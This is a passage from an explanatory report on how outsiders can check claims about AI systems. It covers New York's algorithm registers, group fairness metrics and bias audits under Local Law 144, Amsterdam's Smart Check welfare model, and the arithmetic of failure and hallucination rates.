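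A checker with only black-box access can still test some statements about training data. Suppose a developer states that it did not train on a certain novel. The checker can enter a few lines from the middle of the book and see whether the model continues word for word. Long exact passages are evidence against the statement, although the model may have learned them from quotations elsewhere. If the model doesn't reproduce the text, that proves little, because models don't memorise most of what they train on.

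### New York City's register

New York City's Local Law 35 requires each agency to report every algorithmic tool it used in the previous calendar year, along with its purpose, according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation collects and publishes the reports. A tool must be reported if it analyses data with machine learning or similar methods, helps make decisions or carry out policy, and materially affects the public. For 2025, 58 agencies took part and 19 of them reported 86 tools, up from 55 the year before, according to the office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

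Some entries are specific enough to check. The Administration for Children's Services uses a model to estimate which children in open investigations are most likely to suffer severe harm in the next two years. The agency's quality-assurance unit can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and picks those with the highest estimates. The agency trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on 205,241, which matches the entry's 80–20 split. According to the entry, neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. An auditor could check this by looking at who has access to them, and finding even one investigator who sees the scores would disprove the claim.

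Other entries are much vaguer. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) points out that the health department's HELIX lets staff ask an OpenAI model "general questions" with little indication of what they ask. The technology office reports security cameras that use AI to detect people and vehicles, but their locations are unclear. An outsider could confirm that both tools exist but learn little else about them.

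A register can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. In 2023 state auditors named a tool for finding defects in building facades as an example of AI in the city's Department of Buildings, but the department reported no tools that year. At a hearing in October 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Alex Foard of the technology office how the office made sure agencies disclosed everything. Foard answered that the office advises agencies and sometimes discusses their submissions with them, but that each agency must identify its own tools and certify that it has complied. "We accept that certification," Foard said (transcript in citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024).

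The local newspaper The Forum reported in 2023 that the department lets facade inspectors use AI in addition to their hands-on inspections, but does not require them to report whether they did. This may explain the omission, since the department may not know how often inspectors use such tools and may not regard them as its own. The department reported no tools for 2025 either.

The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026, which found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools and relies on agencies to report them, and that some of its risk assessments are voluntary. The technology office replied that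 its latest register contained a record number of tools.

That record doesn't show that the register is nearly complete, because agencies can add many entries for minor uses and still leave out a tool that materially affects people's rights or safety. In one use reported for 2025, the environmental department made an icon for its noise app with a free version of Google's Gemini, which seems unlikely to have such an effect.

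### Comparing a register with other records

An outsider can look for omissions by comparing a register with records made for other purposes. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) does this for New York State's separate inventory, in which 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported 19 programs, and describes several gaps. The State Police do not appear in the inventory, although according to state contract records they use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two AI tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud.

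Contract records show only what an agency buys, so they would not have shown the child-welfare model, which the city agency built itself, or the free version of Gemini. A thorough checker would also look at job advertisements, technical documents, budget hearings and agencies' own publicity, and ask staff which AI tools they use.

A comparison can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose a checker draws up an independent list of 40 city tools that meet the legal definition, and finds 25 of them in the register. That suggests that the register covers 25/40, or 62.5 per cent, of such tools. If it contains 86 tools, the estimated total is

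86 × 40 / 25 ≈ 138

With only 40 tools on the checker's list, the 95 per cent confidence interval for coverage runs from about 47 to 78 per cent. The estimate also assumes that tools on the checker's list are as likely as other tools to be in the register. Well-known tools are probably more likely to be in both, in which case the true total is higher. The omissions that New York Focus found can't be used for this kind of estimate, because the journalists were looking for gaps and did not draw up a representative list.

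Leaving a tool out of New York State's public inventory is not always a violation, because agencies can ask to withhold it for privacy or safety reasons. The state has not said how many agencies have asked, so an outsider cannot tell whether an agency forgot to report a tool or had a lawful exemption.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies and agencies mainly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they withhold information. Each reason is sometimes justified, but the organization can often leave out the sensitive part and disclose the rest.

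IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind its model, which shows that a company can do so and stay in business. But IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, and developers of the most capable models may have more to lose from revealing their methods. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to show confidential material only to independent auditors looks more realistic for them. Even the Index requires developers to name only the five largest sources of each kind of data.

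New York City discloses that it uses a model to rank child-welfare investigations, what the model predicts and how many cases it was trained on. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the case files, but a much weaker reason to withhold this information. Anthropic has likewise published findings on how people use its models, drawn from a million conversations.

It is harder for outsiders to judge whether security justifies secrecy, since the details that would show this may themselves be sensitive. One indicator in the Index covers how a company protects its model's weights from theft. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the point. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure at this level of detail poses little or no security risk. Governments could apply the same reasoning to their registers. If the police cannot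 name a tool without weakening it, the register could still state how many entries are withheld, and an independent body could examine them in private.

### Does disclosure change anything?

Critics of transparency rules argue that publishing information changes little by itself. The Index suggests that public scoring can get companies to disclose more, at least for a time. In 2024 companies responded to it by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights. After the 2025 Index included a question about this, 8 of its 13 companies had published such information. But these figures only count disclosures, and do not show that any company treated its data workers better or made its model safer.

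Disclosure seems to work better when readers can act on it. The top three companies in the Index are all among the four that market their models mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. These customers can also switch to another supplier, whereas a job applicant can't choose which software an employer uses.

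To strengthen scrutiny of the city's register, the New York City Council voted in November 2025 to create an office that will audit agencies' AI tools, investigate complaints from the public and list the systems it has assessed before use (New York City Council, 2025). The vote was at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The office was due by June 2026, but by the end of that summer the city had budgeted for six positions and announced little else.

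The state's inventory shows what can happen without such an office. It lists Eightfold, an AI hiring platform that the Labor Department uses to match people with jobs and that faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening of applicants. In February 2026 State Senator Kristen Gonzalez asked Dru Rai, head of the state's technology office, how the office was managing such risks. "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk," Rai replied, referring to the Labor Department. The department told New York Focus that it had completed a risk assessment, but did not say whether it had taken further precautions because of the lawsuit. The state's updated guidelines have since dropped a provision that would have required the department to carry out such assessments with Rai's office.

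## Fairness: measuring differences between groups

The simplest comparisons between groups use only a system's decisions, while others also require knowing which decisions were right. A system can pass one comparison and fail another.

### Comparing selection rates

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that a tool selects. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

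selection rate = applicants selected / all applicants in the group

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

That figure is exactly at the threshold set by US federal guidelines from 1978, under which enforcement agencies generally regarded a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, quote the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as calling this "four-fifths rule" "merely a rule of thumb"; it is not the legal definition of discrimination. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

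The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, here 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. A tool with no gap satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Tools with the same ratio can have different gaps. A tool that selects 5 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women also has a ratio of 0.80, but its gap is only one percentage point.

The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. Suppose software flags 2 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women for cheating in a test. It flags women twice as often, yet the ratio of the shares it clears is 0.96/0.98, or 0.98, which suggests almost no difference. Gerchick and colleagues had this problem with two tools, one of them a plagiarism detector, because being "selected" by either was bad for the candidate.

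With 100 people in each group, chance matters a good deal. If a of n₁ women and b of n₂ men succeed, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂))

If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are selected, k is about 1.36 and the interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09, so the result is compatible with anything from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.73 and 0.88. That rules out equal selection rates, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

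Chance can also make an even-handed tool look biased. If a tool selects half of all men and half of all women, a sample of 100 men and 100 women will still produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in ten. An audit that compares many small groups will probably find at least one low ratio.

### Comparing errors

Some systems look for something that is more common in one group than in another. A medical test, for example, should flag a larger share of the group in which the disease is more common, so equal selection rates are not an obvious goal. A checker can instead compare how often the system makes mistakes in each group, provided that someone eventually learns the truth about each person.

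Take a system that flags people as likely to have some property, such as an error in their benefit claim. The share of a group that really has the property is its base rate, p. Three other quantities describe how well the flags work:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the property whom the system flags.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the property whom it misses.
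- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right.

A system has equal error rates if its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same in every group. It has predictive parity if its positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in every group. Its scores are calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the property, whatever their group. A stricter version also requires the score to be a correct probability, so that 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 have the property. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because the people above the cut-off can include many with very high scores in one group and few in another.

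These definitions became famous through COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the software's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the data supported both claims. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and, at cut-offs of 4 or more on its ten-point scale, had predictive parity, but its error rates differed between the two groups at every cut-off in use.

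### Why the criteria conflict

The two findings about COMPAS are connected by arithmetic. In a group of N people, a system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. Since PPV is the share of flags that are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. So

FPR × (1 − p) × N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × p × N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

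FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates p, only the term p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation, so the false-positive rates must differ too.

For example, suppose a system checks two groups of 1,000 people for some property. In both groups, 70 per cent of its flags are right (a PPV of 0.7) and it misses 30 per cent of the people who have the property (an FNR of 0.3). The base rate is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. In the first group, the system finds 350 of the 500 people with the property and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500, a false-positive rate of 30 per cent. In the second, it finds 210 of 300 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, a rate of about 13 per cent. The system is therefore more than twice as likely to flag a person without the property in the first group as in the second, although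 its flags are equally reliable in both.

An engineer could adjust the cut-offs until the false-positive rate was 20 per cent in both groups and the false-negative rate stayed at 30 per cent. The system would then wrongly flag 100 people in the first group and 140 in the second. Its flags would be right 78 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. An official who knew this would have reason to take flags in the second group less seriously, so the groups would again be treated differently.

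Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates affect people if a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. Suppose defendants rated low-risk get 6 months and those rated high-risk get 18. If the false-positive rate is 30 per cent in one group and 13 per cent in another, people who would not have reoffended serve about two months longer on average in the first group. Some risk scores are meant to bring help instead, and in that case people wrongly rated high-risk benefit from the error.

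*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores without a cut-off. The three conditions are calibration in the stricter sense, equal average scores across groups for people who have the property, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly. It can nearly meet all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The proof covers any way of producing scores, so it applies to judges and caseworkers as well as software.

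In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. Such rates, which are taken as given in the theorems, are also measurements. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, and police may arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, so base rates can differ because of policing. Similarly, health-care costs differed for equally sick patients in the data for the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

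A vendor whose product fails one fairness criterion can usually find another that it passes. Checkers therefore have to choose the criterion, like the threshold, before the check, and justify their choice. A good justification considers whom each kind of mistake harms. Mistaken fraud investigations harm innocent people, which is an argument for comparing false-positive rates. A programme that offers extra medical care does more harm by missing sick patients, so false negatives matter more. In hiring, employers never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so checkers can seldom calculate error rates and often have only selection rates to compare.

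### What a New York bias audit contains

New York City's Local Law 144 uses selection rates and impact ratios. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor must calculate them by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish these figures along with the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, the date of the audit, and the source of the data.

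The law sets no minimum ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department leaves it to the auditor to decide what makes an audit statistically significant.

Many hiring tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This method works for any scale, but an employer with 500 applicants for five jobs wouldn't interview half of them, so it can miss differences between groups among the top scorers.

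*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) showed that an impact ratio based on the median can miss large differences in who gets selected. Two groups' scores might both follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 50, but the first group's scores are more tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 6 rather than 14. Half of each group scores above the median of 50, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 60, about 5 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second get through, and the ratio is 0.20.

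Filippi and colleagues also looked at ten scoring models from a recruitment company, with data on 77,460 candidates. The company's actual cut-off was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. In three of 20 comparisons (ten models, each by sex and by ethnicity), the ratio fell below 0.8 for some group at the real cut-off but not at the median. Using the median therefore usually led to the same result, but a job applicant can't know whether her case is one of the exceptions. Filippi and colleagues, who work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, propose measures that average over all possible cut-offs. Where an employer has a fixed cut-off, calculating the ratio at that point would be simpler and more informative.

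### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours checking careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and running keyword searches. Finding one audit on an auditor's site often led them to others. Some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. Two of the six work for the ACLU, which brought D.K.'s complaint against HireVue and Intuit, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

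They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. That share alone doesn't show how many companies ignored the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. City rules let an auditor pool these records from several employers. An employer can rely on the resulting audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

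Pooling results across employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a small employer's settings lead the tool to select 100 of 200 men but only 50 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.50. A large employer selects 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,500 of 5,000 women. Together they select 2,600 of 5,200 men and 2,550 of 5,200 women, a ratio of 0.98, which both employers can publish.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools, and these audits seemed to share results from the same underlying analyses without explaining why. Pooled data may well be the reason, but someone comparing the four companies would mistake the results for four independent findings.

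Another 16 per cent of the reports used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The city's only requirement for such data is an explanation of where it came from. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Nobody can tell from results like these how the tool treats real people. For the remaining 9 per cent, the researchers could not work out what kind of data the auditor had used.

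In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, some for very small groups, so some may be low by chance. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown (by sex, by race, or by both) as a separate set of results, 23 per cent of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. None of these sets was a breakdown by sex alone. In 41 per cent of them, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59 per cent showed no clear pattern, which is roughly what one would expect if chance produced many of them.

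Auditors did not all calculate impact ratios the same way. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the comparison is with the most selected group, yet 54 per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. Some auditors had chosen the comparison group differently, for instance after excluding groups that made up less than 2 per cent of the data. Some published selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. In 62 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job in question.

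The rule that lets auditors leave out groups below 2 per cent often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish it, because it excludes some of the people the law is meant to protect. Their company, Eticas.ai, sells software for these audits. Without the rule, audits would report more figures, but many would have confidence intervals too wide to be useful. It might be better to pool each small group's records over several years and publish the confidence interval with each figure.

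Companies sometimes drew conclusions that their figures did not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the numbers of applicants. BABL AI, the company behind Lam and colleagues' criterion audit, declared that a tool had "passed" various standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that reported a failure. This may be because clients prefer not to publish failures, but it means readers learn little from a published pass.

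### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. In 83 per cent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. City rules forbid auditors from guessing it, for example from names. Auditors must report how many applicants have missing information, but they leave these applicants out of the ratios.

If the earlier tool, which selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, also selected 20 of 40 applicants whose sex is unknown, the published ratio would still be 0.80, but the true ratio would depend on the sex of those 40 applicants.

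Suppose that all 20 of the selected applicants are men and all 20 of the rejected ones are women. The tool has then selected 70 of 120 men and 40 of 120 women:

(40/120) / (70/120) = 0.333 / 0.583 ≈ 0.57

In the opposite case, the tool selected 60 of 120 women and 50 of 120 men. Women then have the higher selection rate, and the men's impact ratio is 0.417/0.50, or 0.83. If the 40 unknowns divide evenly and the tool selected half of the women and half of the men among them, the women's ratio is also 0.83. The published data are compatible with all these possibilities. A confidence interval doesn't cover this problem, because a larger sample with the same share of unknowns would leave the same range of possible ratios.

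Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits, but most of these did not say how many of the unknown applicants the tool had selected. They therefore assumed that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If the group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, its selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

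They divided both ends of the range by the selection rate of the most selected group. With the numbers above, the women's rate lies between 40/140 and 80/140, and the ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. The method holds the men's rate fixed at 0.50, so it misses the second scenario above, in which the women's rate is 1.2 times the men's. The result illustrates the uncertainty but does not give its outer limits.

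On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing people probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower than that, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race. For the smallest groups, a few missing answers were enough to make any ratio possible.

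Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by publishing the selection rate for unknown applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If a tool selected 45 per cent of known applicants but only 20 per cent of unknown ones, that difference alone would need explaining.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Unlike employers in New York, whose measure was chosen for them, the city of Amsterdam chose its own when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can involve requests for bank statements and visits to the applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

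Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The journalists got the model and its code through a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

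Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the original model on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
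| False-positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | Share of people not worth investigating whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of these criteria, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The percentages imply that investigators considered about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the others worth investigating. Because these base rates differed, no adjustment could have made the two groups equal on all four criteria.

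The city chose the false-positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. This is a reasonable defence, but the shares can be equal even when innocent people in one group are more likely to be flagged than those in another. If the model wrongly flags 50 people in each of two groups of 1,000, the shares are equal. But if 500 people in the first group and 900 in the second have done nothing wrong, an innocent person's risk of being flagged is 10 per cent in the first group and 5.6 per cent in the second.

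To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

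The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved it, the city did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and wrongdoing in the data, so characteristics that tend to go with nationality became less useful for prediction. After retraining, the false-positive shares were almost equal, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as expected from the arithmetic. The model also became less fair to parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, and the city had not checked for this.

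In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the pattern had reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones. It also reported that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Part of the reason may be that more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants, but that doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

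The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account, in which the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, so it is hard to tell which comparison between the model and the caseworkers is sound.

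The two descriptions of the bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women's risk of being wrongly flagged would be about 22 per cent higher than men's, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 7 per cent lower to 62 per cent higher. With numbers like these, journalists could correctly report a difference, and the city would also be right to say that it might be due to chance.

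Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He had required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, and the pilot could not provide it. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. By the time the project was stopped, the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had advised against the project in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

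Groot Wassink put the burden of proof on the model, which is defensible for software that can send investigators to people's homes. But the caseworkers who took over again had never had to meet that standard, and the city's own test had found them biased. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's public entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use but still gives the finding from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

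### Fairness to a group and fairness to a person

Some critics think the choice between such measures matters less than the people making it suppose. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, has since come to doubt the approach. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not yet committed. He thinks the justice of that practice has little to do with differences between groups.

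Narayanan has a similar objection to audits of hiring tools. A tool that scores applicants at random will select men and women at about the same rate, and so do well in a bias audit, even though its scores are useless for choosing staff. He knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists tested the video-interview software Retorio, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. An applicant rejected for such a reason has grounds for complaint, whatever the tool's impact ratio. Above all, Narayanan wants people to be able to get an explanation and to appeal.

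Equal figures for large groups can also hide unfairness to smaller groups within them. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, warned that a model could be balanced between migrants and others and still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, until the confidence intervals are too wide to show whether the model treats the groups differently.

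These are good reasons not to treat an impact ratio as proof of fairness, but the ratio is still needed. The example tool rejected 60 women, and each of their files may look ordinary. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, it would have rejected 50. Assuming that the men and women were equally qualified, ten women lost out. Nobody could have discovered this by studying a single file, although the total doesn't show which ten they were. Counting also revealed the caseworkers' bias in Amsterdam.

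Narayanan accepts group measures as a way to diagnose possible problems in the wider process, but objects to treating them as targets. When they are used for diagnosis, a low ratio is a reason to examine the tool's inputs, the cut-off and individual cases. A good ratio does not justify refusing someone an appeal. Narayanan also credits public scrutiny of bias with some corrections, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool that was biased against women.

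A more direct test for an individual is to change one characteristic and see whether the result changes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend such counterfactual tests because equal selection rates don't establish that a model assesses each person's qualifications properly. Changing the entry for "sex" or "race" is not enough if the software can infer it from other information, such as the languages an applicant speaks. In D.K.'s case, a checker would have to run the same answers through HireVue's software in a hearing speaker's voice.

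## Reliability: estimating how often a system fails

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. Whoever publishes one has to decide what counts as a failure, what counts as a use and which conditions to include. Suppose software that drafts medical notes makes one serious error per 100,000 statements. If each note contains 50 statements, that is one serious error per 2,000 notes. A hospital that mistakes the first figure for a rate per note will get 50 times as many errors as it expects. The rate also depends on conditions such as whether a doctor corrects the notes before anyone counts the errors.

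### Three rates from one test

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, lets an AI model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, has an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent.

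Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore gets 39 right and 61 × 0.81, or about 49, wrong, and declines the other 12. Claude 4.5 Haiku gets 16 right and about 22 wrong, and declines 62. The same results give three different rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| questions not answered correctly | 81% | 26% |
| all questions | 49% | 22% |
| answers given | 56% | 58% |

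GPT-5 looks three times as bad in the top row and slightly better in the bottom row. The top row measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know, which is useful to a developer. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the bottom row.

For a given hallucination rate, the gap between the top and bottom rows widens as models become more accurate. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, it answers about 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly, so only 28 per cent of the answers it gives are false.

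### What a clean record proves

Very low failure rates are hard to establish because a test may not produce a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, a checker can set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

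p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 such trials, the bound is about 3 per cent. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 470,000 trials.

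Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000, on its website, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries across its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate was per summary, the claim allowed for up to 54 summaries with a severe hallucination.

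To support the claim with a clean sample, reviewers would have to compare 300,000 summaries with the underlying records. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers overlooked half of the severe errors, they would need twice as many summaries. The rule also assumes independent trials. One hospital's unusual abbreviations might cause the same error repeatedly, so 300,000 summaries from four hospitals would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Software could do a first screening, but someone would then have to measure how many errors it misses.

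In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. The state had alleged that the advertised rates were probably inaccurate and might have broken its consumer protection law. Under the main condition, as described in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement imposed no fine. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one.

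The settlement did not establish the true rate. Hospitals would learn from a published definition whether Pieces counts errors per summary or per statement and what makes an error "severe". But Pieces can choose disclosure instead of an audit, so it can comply without anyone outside the company testing the figure.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

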